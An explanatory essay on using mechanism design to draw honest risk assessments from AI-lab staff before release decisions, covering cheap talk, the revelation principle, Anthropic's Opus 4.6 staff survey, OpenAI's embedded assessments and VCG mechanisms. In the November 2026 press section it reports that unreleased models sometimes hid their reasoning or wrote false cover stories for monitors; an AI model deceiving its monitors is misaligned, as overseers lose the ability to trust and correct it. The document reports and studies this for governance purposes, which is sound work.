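# Getting honest risk assessments from staff before a release decision

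## The decision, the people asked and why a plain question can fail

Getting honest risk assessments from staff is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose the rules of a group decision when the participants know different things and want different things. Here, an AI developer is deciding whether to release a new model or hold it back. The person or committee that decides seldom has the closest view of the risk. Evaluators measure what the model can do, red-teamers attack it to find failures, security engineers look for ways outsiders could steal or misuse it, and product staff know what customers will do with it. Each has seen some private evidence, which economists call a signal.

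Each of them also has a stake, meaning what she personally gains or loses if the model is released rather than held. A release may bring her a bonus or a promotion, and a hold may free computing time for a project she prefers. People also differ in how much harm they consider acceptable for a given benefit. An employee who answers "hold" on a staff survey may have seen something alarming, may stand to gain from a delay, or may be more cautious than her employer. The decision-maker needs to know what she saw, but he can't infer it from that answer alone.

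### A running example

Suppose releasing is worth +10 to the developer if no serious incident follows and −90 if one does, and holding is worth 0. If the probability of a serious incident is p, releasing is worth 10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p on average. The break-even risk is therefore 10%, and the developer should release if the risk is below that and hold if it is above.

The model has a serious flaw with a prior probability of 5%, and a flaw, if it exists, causes an incident. Three employees have each examined the model separately. If the flaw exists, each sees a worrying signal with probability 0.7. If it does not, each still sees one with probability 0.2, a false alarm. Bayes' rule then gives the risk after k worrying signals out of three:

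P(flaw | k) = 0.05 × 0.7^k × 0.3^(3−k) / [0.05 × 0.7^k × 0.3^(3−k) + 0.95 × 0.2^k × 0.8^(3−k)]

For two worrying signals the first product is 0.05 × 0.49 × 0.3 = 0.00735 and the second is 0.95 × 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.0304, so the risk is 0.00735 / 0.03775, or 19.5%.

| Worrying signals | How often this happens | Pooled risk | Average value of releasing | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8% | 0.3% | +9.7 | release |
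| 1 | 37.4% | 2.5% | +7.5 | release |
| 2 | 11.3% | 19.5% | −9.5 | hold |
| 3 | 2.5% | 69% | −59.3 | hold |

With no evidence from staff, the developer would release at the prior risk of 5%, for an average value of +5. With all three signals, it would hold the release in about 14% of cases and average about +7.5. Honest reports are therefore worth about 2.5 per decision, a quarter of the value of a trouble-free release. This calculation assumes that the signals are independent given whether the flaw is present. If all three employees had run the same test, the second and third reports of concern would add much less evidence.

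An employee who doesn't know what her colleagues have seen will put the risk at about 16% if she has seen a worrying signal and about 2% if she hasn't. If she has seen one, shares the developer's 10% bar, has no stake in the decision and answers honestly, she will say "hold". But if her two colleagues saw nothing worrying, the right decision is to release. Her honest recommendation is misleading because she had to combine her own evidence with a guess about theirs.

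Personal stakes and different risk tolerances make the problem worse. Suppose an employee values the outcomes as the developer does but gains an extra b, in the same units, if the model is released. She favours release whenever p is below (10 + b)/100. With b = 6, her threshold is 16%, just above the 15.6% that she computes after a worrying signal, so she says "release" whatever she has seen. With b = −9, her threshold is 1%, and she always says "hold". A third person, who has no stake but counts an incident as −990 instead of −90, also has a 1% threshold and always says "hold". The decision-maker learns something about these people's interests or values from their answers, but nothing about the model.

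### What an unpaid message can convey

Asking honest staff for a probability instead of a recommendation helps, since a number can be combined with other numbers. But an employee who cares about the decision can choose her number for its effect. The University of Chicago's *The Need for Information*, a set of lecture slides on mechanism design, has an example from public health. Anthony Fauci, who advised the US government during the Covid-19 pandemic, said he had put the share of people who must be immune at 70 to 75 percent when polls showed about half of Americans willing to take a vaccine. When newer surveys showed 60 percent or more, he thought he could "nudge this up a bit" and went to 80 or 85.

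Economists call a message cheap talk when it affects the sender only through what the listener chooses to do in response. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed an informed sender whose message influences a receiver's action. In equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour), the sender reveals only the range her observation falls in, such as "low" or "high". The number of ranges she can distinguish depends on how far her interests differ from the receiver's. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, works through a standard case in which the observation is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the one it prefers, and the sender wants an action higher than the receiver's ideal by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, she can send at most two distinct messages,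 "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". If it is 0.25 or more, her message conveys nothing about what she observed.

That model suits a decision with many possible settings, such as how many weeks to delay a launch. A choice between two options leaves less room for informative messages. If different messages lead to release with different probabilities, any sender who wants release picks the one that makes it most likely, whether she thinks the risk is 1% or 9%, and any sender who wants a hold picks the one that makes release least likely. The message then reveals which option she wants, but no finer detail about the risk. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2023) proves that with two actions, in the best equilibrium for the sender, either she recommends the action she prefers and the receiver obeys, or her message conveys nothing and he acts on what he already believed.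 Economists call the second outcome babbling. It is always an equilibrium, because if the receiver ignores messages, the sender has no reason to choose them carefully.

A case separate from the running example shows both outcomes. A single adviser knows the risk, and the decision-maker knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 30%. He will release only if he expects the risk to be under 10%. Suppose she favours release up to a risk of 25%. If she says "release", he infers that the risk is between 0 and 25%, with a mean of 12.5%, and he holds. If she says "hold", the mean is 27.5% and he holds again. Saying "the risk is under 10%" would not help, because if he believed it, she would also say it when the risk was 20%. The risk is under 10% one time in three, and in those cases the developer gives up a release that both of them want.

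If she instead favours release only up to a risk of 5%, "release" implies a mean risk of 2.5% and "hold" implies 17.5%, so he still follows her both times. Her threshold has replaced his, and when the risk is between 5% and 10% he holds a model that he would have released had he known what she knew. He also follows more permissive advisers, as long as their threshold is at most 20%, because the mean risk behind "release" is then no higher than 10%. An adviser with a threshold of 18% will get models released at a risk of 17%, and he will be right to follow her because the alternative is to learn nothing.

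Plain questions can still work. When sender and receiver rank the options in the same way, as Wolitzky notes, an equilibrium with full disclosure exists. Also, in the basic model nobody minds lying, but many people dislike lying to colleagues. However, the decision-maker usually cannot tell which of his staff share his bar, and he cannot catch a liar by comparing answers. A disagreement would expose a false report if two advisers had observed exactly the same fact, but in the running example two honest employees disagree 42% of the time when the flaw exists and 32% when it does not.

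### Terms for comparing procedures

A better procedure would attach consequences to reports. What it can achieve depends first on what the participants care about. Under private values, an option's worth to one person does not depend on what others know. A fixed launch bonus of $20,000, for example, is worth the same to a product manager whatever the red team has found. Under interdependent values, one person's evidence changes what the option is worth to others. *Interdependent Public Projects* (Cohen, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an auction for drilling rights, where one bidder's information about the oil matters to every bidder, and extends the analysis to projects that a whole community shares. A release resembles those projects. An employee who cares about incidents as the developer does values release at +7.5 when one of the three signals is worrying and at −9.5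 when two are, even if someone else holds the second signal.

A procedure is incentive compatible when each participant does best by reporting truthfully. This definition does not specify what each participant may assume about the others, and that assumption makes a large difference.

In the most demanding version, telling the truth is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best report whatever the others say. The textbook case is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values the object at 70. If the highest rival bid is 60, a truthful bid wins and gains her 10, while a lower bid can't increase that gain and might lose it. If the highest rival bid is 80, she could win only by bidding more than her value, and she would lose 10. As emphasized in the University of Chicago slides, her own bid never sets the price she pays,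 so she has nothing to gain by bidding below her value.

This standard generally can't be met when values are interdependent. *Fair Division with Interdependent Values* (2023) explains that in an auction, if one participant misreports, another may no longer know what the object is worth to her. The usual replacement is ex post equilibrium, in which reporting truthfully is best for each participant whatever evidence the others hold, provided that they report it truthfully. *Private Interdependent Valuations* (2021) describes this as a lack of regret, meaning that after seeing everyone's true signals, nobody wishes she had reported differently.

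The running example shows that truth can be an ex post equilibrium without being a dominant strategy. Suppose all three employees share the developer's bar and have no stake, and the rule is to hold if at least two report a worrying signal. If her colleagues are truthful, an employee who tells the truth makes the count correct and so gets the decision she wants. But if only she saw a worrying signal and one colleague falsely reports one too, her truthful report brings the count to two and stops a release with a risk of 2.5%. She would have wanted that release to go ahead, so she would have done better to lie.

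Bayesian incentive compatibility is a weaker requirement still. Telling the truth need only be each participant's best choice on average, given their beliefs about the others' evidence and assuming the others are truthful. Myerson's Nobel Prize lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives an example in which an object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $100 or $20 to the buyer, with all four combinations equally likely. Under the plan he derives, a $0 seller and a $100 buyer trade at $50. A $0 seller facing a $20 buyer trades with probability 5/6 at $20, and an $80 seller facing a $100 buyer trades with probability 5/6 at $80. A $0 seller expects $33.33 whether he tells the truth or claims $80, so he has no reason to lie. If he learned beforehand that the buyer had reported $100, he would expect $66.67 from lying and $50 from telling the truth. A procedure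 of this type can therefore fail if staff see each other's answers before giving their own.

The last term is transferable utility, which means that money has the same value to everyone in every outcome, so a payment, or transfer, can offset any gain or loss. The assumption fits a product manager who loses a $20,000 bonus if the model is held back but would be just as content with $20,000 from another budget. It is much less plausible for someone who fears that an incident could kill people, or whose equity in the company is worth far more than any payment on offer.

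### The revelation principle and the decision-maker's promise

An organization can collect opinions in many ways, including meetings, memos, ballots, bets and interviews by an outsider. The revelation principle makes it possible to reason about all of them at once. It states that a procedure in which everyone reports the truth can achieve any result that another procedure achieves in equilibrium. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), and several economists extended it later that decade.

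Myerson explains the proof by imagining a trustworthy mediator. The mediator can start from any existing procedure and the strategies people use in it, including their exaggerations. He asks each person in confidence what she knows, works out what she would have said under the old procedure, feeds those statements into it and carries out the result. If an employee used to double her risk estimate to be heard, the mediator doubles it for her. Lying to the mediator would be equivalent to switching strategies in the old procedure, and in equilibrium no such switch would have benefited her. So honesty is now an equilibrium, and the outcome is the same as before.

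The principle is most useful for showing what no procedure can achieve. If no truthful procedure can deliver "hold when at least two have seen something worrying", given the employees' stakes, no arrangement of meetings and ballots can deliver it in equilibrium either. The principle does not guarantee that people will settle on the honest equilibrium. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2007 economics award flags this as a remaining problem, and it arises in the running example. Under the two-report rule, if everyone expects the others to say "nothing worrying" regardless of what they have seen, no single report can stop the release, so nobody has a reason to speak up.

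The mediator in the proof also does exactly what he promised with the reports, but a real decision-maker can read them and then do as he likes. Suppose the company announces the two-report rule, but staff suspect that the chief executive would release at any risk below 25%. After two worried reports the risk is 19.5%, so they expect him to hold only if all three are worried. Consider an employee whose own limit is 10% and who has seen nothing alarming. Her report matters only if both colleagues are worried, and in that case she wants a hold. She therefore says she is worried, as she would have if she had seen something, so her report no longer provides any evidence. Doubt about the promise is enough to cause this, even though she has no stake in the launch and shares the company's official view of acceptable risk.

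The revelation principle holds only in part when promises are weak. Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, showed that with one informed person, the designer can still ask directly and make truth an optimal answer, but the person may not always give it. *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, which covers several agents with transferable utility, shows that up-front payments restore the result when one person has private information but not when more than one does, which is the normal situation before a release. A binding promise to pay for advice does not fully replace a binding promise about the decision. Krishna and Morgan (2008), in *Contracting for information under imperfect commitment*, found that when a principal can commit to pay but not to a decision, his best contract never buys everything the adviser knows,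 even though he could buy it all.

A more promising response is to control what the decision-maker finds out. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, argue that a mechanism should specify the information its designer obtains as well as the outcome. In the running example, an intermediary could collect the three reports and tell the chief executive only whether at least two employees were worried. The average risk after a "yes" is 28%, because a "yes" includes the cases in which all three were worried. Even an executive with a private threshold of 25% would then hold the release, so the two-report rule becomes believable and the employee who saw nothing alarming can safely say so. This works only as long as the executive cannot find out the exact count.

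## How AI developers ask their staff today

In the best-documented case of an AI developer asking its own staff about a model's dangers, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees in early 2026 on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The question was about the model's capabilities rather than the likelihood of an incident, but the answer mattered for the release. Anthropic assigns each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), which has its own safeguards, and it gave Opus 4.6 ASL-3 protections. A finding that the model could do the researcher's job would have pointed to ASL-4.

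Anthropic had already surveyed staff about the earlier Opus 4.5. That model's system card, the document describing its testing, lists an "internal model use survey" after a series of automated tests of how well the model works on its own. By the time of Opus 4.6, most of those tests had become too easy for the models. Anthropic argued publicly that the risks were low in its February 2026 Risk Report. According to *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, Anthropic judged the model's ability, and therefore the risk, primarily from the survey. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought ASL-3 was the right result but that the system for reaching it had broken down.

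### The 16 answers and METR's review

Anthropic titled the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff in the first sentence that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in ASL-4 on AI R&D". The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4, an entry-level researcher, within three months. Anthropic asked respondents to assume modest improvements in tooling and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The question was in a table whose label referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

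Eleven people chose the lowest answer, and Anthropic then sent direct messages to the five who chose something else. It later explained that the five had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also said it expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous in the future". In the Risk Report, it wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

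One of the five had never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that an accurate summary would have said that fifteen people were below 50% after follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR (2026) called the miscount a significant issue in the summary of its original review, but dropped the point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report. It also expected Anthropic to restore the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the scaffolding improvements and the Risk Report had left out.

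METR's main complaint was the scale, since an answer of "unlikely" could mean any probability from 0 to 50%. It also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work, especially with models they have not used for long. Its earlier randomized trials with software developers had given it reason for scepticism about such judgments. METR rated the small sample, the wording and the selective follow-up as minor problems. It had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and nothing in them suggested strong pressure.

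METR also objected to the threshold because a model could dramatically speed up AI research without fully replacing a researcher. For instance, it could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Sixteen confident and accurate answers of "no" would therefore not have ruled out such a speedup.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this largely on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original Risk Report. One limitation of the review, which METR disclosed, is that Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic did not use the veto and asked for no redactions.

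### The survey as a way of eliciting evidence

In the running example, an employee who has seen a worrying signal estimates the risk at about 16%, and one who hasn't estimates it at about 2%. Both estimates are far below the 50% cut-off, so either employee would honestly choose "unlikely". The developer would therefore get three answers of "unlikely" whatever the employees had seen, even if all three had seen a worrying signal and the pooled risk was 69%.

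METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage. In the running example, letting employees enter any percentage would solve the problem if everyone were honest. The developer could tell from a reply of 16% or 2% which signal the employee had seen, then count the worrying signals and apply Bayes' rule. Averaging the percentages would not work, because three replies of 16% average to 16%, while the correct pooled figure is 69%.

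It is harder to ensure that staff answer honestly. The survey was not anonymous to the people who ran it, because they knew whom to message. Respondents also knew how each answer would bear on the ASL-4 decision, since the survey's title and first sentence named that safety level. METR thought it plausible that this wording made staff somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled ASL-4 out. All the respondents worked for the company whose product was under review, and employees of AI companies often own shares in them. An outsider cannot rule out that some staff answered less than honestly, though none of this shows that anyone did.

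Following up only the alarming answers creates a bias even if everyone is honest and nobody applies pressure. Suppose 4 of 16 employees think the model will cross the threshold and 12 don't, and one in four of each group misreads the question and ticks the opposite box. Six people then give the alarming answer, three of them by mistake. If the company questions only those six, it corrects the three mistakes and reports a count of three. It misses the fourth worried employee, who ticked "unlikely" by mistake and was never questioned. Questioning all 16, or a random selection from both sides, would remove the bias.

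The practice may also affect the next survey. Staff will have learned that only one answer leads to a conversation with the people responsible for the assessment, which gives employees who are unsure a small reason to avoid that answer.

Sixteen people is also a small sample. If the fifteen who ended up below 50% were chosen at random from a large staff, as many as 18% of the staff could still have held the opposite view, at 95% confidence. And their answers were probably not independent, since colleagues who use the same model on the same kind of work share many of the same observations.

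Many questions about AI risk have no date when the answer can be checked, but the survey's did, and a better procedure could use this feature. The survey asked for a forecast over three months, after which somebody could have checked, at least roughly, whether the model was doing an entry-level researcher's job.

By August 2026 Anthropic was assessing a model it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes the company's next Risk Report, which said that staff used "Model 2" heavily for coding, data generation and agentic work (multi-step tasks that a model does on its own). Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to its successor Mythos. Such a model can do harm inside the company before anyone proposes a launch, so a survey timed to the release decision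 would come too late or never take place.

### Who decides and where dissent goes

In the large developers' published policies, staff evidence reaches the release decision through a few senior people. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the chief executive or someone he designated made the decision, and a board committee had oversight. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left approval to internal governance bodies.

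In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to serve as the safety framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires and as the public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who appoint part of the board, may request an outside review of a Risk Report. It had not done so for the August report, as thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* noted.

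A channel for reporting breaches doesn't suit many disagreements about risk. An employee may accept that her company fully followed its policy and still put the risk at 20% when the official estimate is 2%. She has no breach to report, and unless someone asks for her estimate and writes it down, the people who make the decision may see only a summary.

The Opus 4.6 survey shows how a summary can leave out staff members' doubts. Anthropic disclosed in the system card that five people had first given a different answer. But in the Risk Report, where it made its case for low risk, Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned about the missing answer only through private correspondence with the company. Someone who read only the Risk Report would not have known that anyone had hesitated.

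### What employees have told reporters

Some disagreements have reached the public through the press. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported claims by three anonymous OpenAI employees that the company had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to meet its May launch date (Ayag, *GPT-4o launched with rushed safety tests, OpenAI employees say*). One said OpenAI had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners" and acknowledged only that the launch had been stressful for staff.

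Futurism's *Whistleblowers Say OpenAI Broke Promise to Rigorously Test AI for Danger* reports a third view, from a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for severe risks. This person said the team had "squeezed" its tests into a single week but had completed them thanks to earlier dry runs, and added, "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again.'" The insiders broadly agreed that the schedule was short but disagreed about whether it was good enough.

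The complaint about the party, if accurate, suggests a problem separate from the short schedule. Staff who believe the launch date is fixed have little reason to assess the risk or argue about it, because they expect their answer to change nothing, which is the babbling outcome of cheap talk. More testing time would not help unless a bad result could still delay the launch.

The reports of November 2026 cover more people and a larger question, whether the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed a safe release was possible. Researchers reported that these models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.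 Some staff thought the problems were fixable, some wanted to keep such models for internal use, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "[k]eeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

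More than two dozen sources make it hard to dismiss the concern as one person's grievance, but their accounts don't show how common it is, because worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones. The Opus 4.6 survey had the opposite weakness, because the employer chose the question, knew who gave which answer and wrote the summary. A decision-maker needs the evidence each person has seen about a particular model, collected in the same way from worried and unworried staff, and neither source can provide that. Employees who speak to the press also take a personal risk, which became more visible when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

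### What outside assessors may do with an employee's account

An outside evaluator working inside the company could, in principle, hear staff in confidence and report to the board or the public. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. Three, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, test AI models or audit the tests that developers run. The fourth, Goodfire, studies how models work internally. The resources OpenAI said it would provide included "discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

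Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI selects the employees the team may speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, it must bring OpenAI in before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the same report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet more employees, and that it expects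 to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo can publish information from these conversations with employees only if OpenAI attests to it (formally confirms it) or Apollo can establish the finding independently, according to Apollo's statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

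Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for part of a training run. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and, if it found one, publish the finding on its own authority. Her account would have served as a tip, and the rule would have done little harm. If Apollo had no access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm her account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report only that the company had declined to attest to something relevant.

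Readers can still learn something from a refusal. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of the statements Apollo submits are damaging and OpenAI never attests to those. Suppose it also declines 20% of the harmless ones for confidentiality. The probability that a refused statement was damaging is then 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20), or 68%. If OpenAI declined half of the harmless statements, the probability would fall to 46%. The right to disclose refusals is therefore most useful when the company rarely refuses, and a company with something to hide could weaken the signal by refusing often.

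The rule protects the reader more than the employee. The intermediary described earlier made honesty safer by telling the chief executive only part of what he had heard from staff. Here, OpenAI must know what an employee said before it can attest to it, so an employee with something unwelcome to say has to expect that the company will hear of it. OpenAI may also be able to guess who said it, because it approved the people Apollo could meet. The three dismissed researchers also objected to the terms, arguing that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. thezvi adds that OpenAI had ostensibly fired them over the way they shared information in an outside safety collaboration, which could make other employees more cautious with assessors.

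Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on their requests for access, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. But the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes directly to that committee, and it will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, and it says that its access is not "employee-like".

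Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation cannot be independent if its subject has the final say over much of what the investigators examine. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements confirm the restrictions the article lists. The assessors can still contribute a good deal, because they will see training data, unreleased models and monitoring records that outsiders normally don't. They are less well placed to find out what employees think about a coming release. In the first phase, METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run, and Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up assessment of about eight weeks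 in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform release decisions.

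## Charging people whose report changes the decision: the pivotal mechanism

In the surveys and interviews described so far, an employee can exaggerate without penalty. The pivotal mechanism makes her pay if her report changes the outcome. Each person states, in money, how much better or worse off she would be if the company released the model instead of holding it. The company adds up the numbers and releases the model if the total is positive. Anyone whose number changed the result pays an amount equal to the others' combined net loss from the change.

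Edward Clarke published the pivotal mechanism in 1971, and Theodore Groves published a more general version in 1973. Saijo (2004), in *Design Science*, notes that the mechanism is mathematically equivalent to the second-price auction. William Vickrey had analysed that auction in 1961, so economists call the whole family Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms.

### The charge and why truth is the best answer

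Suppose a release would earn a product manager a bonus, get an engineer promoted, and take computing time from a researcher who needs it for another project. They value the release at +$40,000, +$30,000 and −$60,000, respectively. The total is +$10,000, so the company goes ahead with the release.

| Person | Stated value | Total of the other two | Decision without her | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
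| Product manager | +40 | −30 | hold | 30 |
| Engineer | +30 | −20 | hold | 20 |
| Researcher | −60 | +70 | release | 0 |

Let r be one person's stated value and O the total of everyone else's. The company releases if r + O > 0. If O alone would have led to a different decision, the person is pivotal and pays |O|, the size of the others' total. Otherwise she pays nothing.

To see why truth is a dominant strategy, take someone whose true value is v and hold the others' statements fixed, whatever they are.

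If O is zero or negative, the others alone would hold the model. She can accept that and end up with 0, or she can state a number above |O|, get the model released and end up with v − |O|. She prefers release exactly when v is greater than |O|, which is also exactly when stating v truthfully gets the model released.

If O is positive, the others alone would release. She can accept this and end up with v, or she can force a hold, pay O and end up with −O. She prefers to force the hold exactly when v is below −O, and that is again when a truthful statement does it. (If v equals −O, she doesn't mind which happens.)

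The others' reports set what the product manager pays under each decision, and her own report only affects which decision is made. She would pay 30 for a release. Reporting its value to her as 400 instead of 40 would gain her nothing, and if the others' total had been −50, reporting 400 would have made her pay 50 for a release worth 40 to her.

The proof assumes that v is fixed and that she can subtract a charge from it, so it holds only under private values and transferable utility.

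### What the stated number contains

Even when everyone tells the truth, the developer learns only what a release is worth to each person. In the running example, an employee with no stake who values the outcomes as the developer does would state 10 − 100p, treating the units as money. Suppose three employees each state −6:

- One has no stake and puts the risk at 16%.
- Another puts the risk at 2% but would personally lose 14 from a release.
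- A third also puts the risk at 2% and has no stake, but counts an incident as −790 instead of −90.

The developer can't tell these answers apart, even though all three are honest. As with a plain recommendation, a developer that needs the probability of harm has to ask for it another way.

The total also leaves out people who were not asked. If an incident would hurt members of the public, their losses count only to the extent that a participant is willing to pay on their behalf. In the table, all three values come from bonuses, promotions and computing time, so the mechanism would release the model at any level of risk. It settles a conflict of interest among the staff but doesn't determine whether the model is safe enough.

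### Agreements between colleagues

The proof covers only one person acting alone. If the product manager and the engineer agree to state 100 each, the total is 140 and the company releases as before. But neither of them is pivotal any longer, because the other two numbers add up to +40 in each case. So neither pays anything, and together they save 50.

They could do this even if the release were worth only 5 to each of them. The researcher would then lose 60 from it, and the other two would gain 10 in total. To stop the release, she would have to state a value below −200 and pay 200.

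The agreement also needs little enforcement. Once the engineer has stated 100, the product manager gets the release for free whether she states 100 or her true 5, so she has no reason to break her word. But if she did state 5, the engineer would be pivotal and would owe 55 for a release worth 5 to him. Each therefore has to trust the other, which is easier for colleagues who work together every day than for strangers in a laboratory. Collecting the numbers privately does little to prevent such an agreement, because the two can make it beforehand.

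### Where the money goes

In the original example, the company collects 50 in payments for a decision that benefits its staff by only 10 in total. If that money were wasted, the three employees would together be 40 worse off than if the company had held back the model. A majority vote would have led to the same release without charging anyone, so voting can be the better rule when the payments are wasted.

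If the company returns the money in equal shares, truth is no longer the best answer. With truthful statements, each person would get back 16.7. If the product manager states 31 instead of 40, the total is still positive, at +1, and she still pays 30. But the engineer's charge rises from 20 to 29, because the total without him is now −29. The company collects 59 and returns 19.7 to each person, so the product manager gains 3 by understating her value.

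A refund preserves the incentive to report honestly only if it doesn't depend on the recipient's own report. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that no set of such refunds can return exactly what the company collects in every case if the company always chooses the option with the higher total and honesty remains a dominant strategy. The problem arises even with two people, where the one with the stronger preference wins and pays the size of the other's number if they disagree, and nobody pays if they agree.

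Suppose Ann states either +10 or +30 and Ben states either −20 or +20. If Ben states −20, the company collects 10 when Ann states +10 and 20 when she states +30. Ann's refund can't depend on her own number, so for the company to refund exactly what it collects, Ben's refund must be 10 higher when she states +30. If Ben states +20, the company collects nothing in either case, so his refund must be the same for both of her numbers. These requirements contradict each other because Ben's refund can't depend on his own number.

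The payments can balance exactly if the company accepts some wrong decisions. It could pick one person at random, ignore her number and give her whatever the others pay. Reporting truthfully would still be a dominant strategy, but in the example the company would hold the model whenever it picked the product manager or the engineer, even though the full total favours release.

More simply, the employer can keep the charges, which transfers money from staff to the company without wasting any. It can also pay each participant a fixed sum in advance, equal to the average charge it expects. Because this sum doesn't depend on what anyone reports, it doesn't change their incentives, and over many decisions the company roughly breaks even.

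But the company now profits from disagreement. If someone in management had invented the researcher's −60, the company would have collected 50 from two people who would otherwise have paid nothing. The same problem arises if the developer adds its own interest in the release to the total. Suppose it values the release at +5. If it reports +5, it collects 25 from the product manager and 15 from the engineer. If it reports −5 instead, the release still goes ahead and the developer collects 35 and 25, which is 20 more. A developer that includes its own interest should therefore let an outsider keep the money.

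Fixed payments also don't protect individuals from losses. The researcher loses 60 when the company releases the model, so she would opt out and keep the status quo if she could. Compensating her for whatever loss she states would encourage her to overstate it. *Binary public decisions with a status quo* (Athanasiou and Valletta, 2023) studies this case and describes the truthful mechanisms that need no outside money, respect voluntary participation and are not dominated by another mechanism with the same properties. There are infinitely many, but the pivotal mechanism isn't one of them because it leaves the researcher worse off than under the status quo.

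### Balancing the budget by relying on beliefs

In the 1970s, Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, found a way to balance the budget exactly. Their expected-externality mechanism pays each person the average effect of her report on the others, calculated from what everyone believes about the others' values before anyone reports. The other participants fund this payment, so no money enters or leaves the group.

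Suppose two employees each value a release at either +40 or −20, with equal probability, and both know these odds. The company releases if the total of their stated values is positive, which happens unless both state −20. If Ann states +40, the company releases whatever Ben says, and the average effect on him is half of 40 − 20, or +10. If she states −20, the company releases only if Ben states +40, and the average effect on him is half of 40, or +20. Ben pays Ann the average effect of her statement on him, which is 10 if she states +40 and 20 if she states −20. Ann pays Ben for his statement on the same scale.

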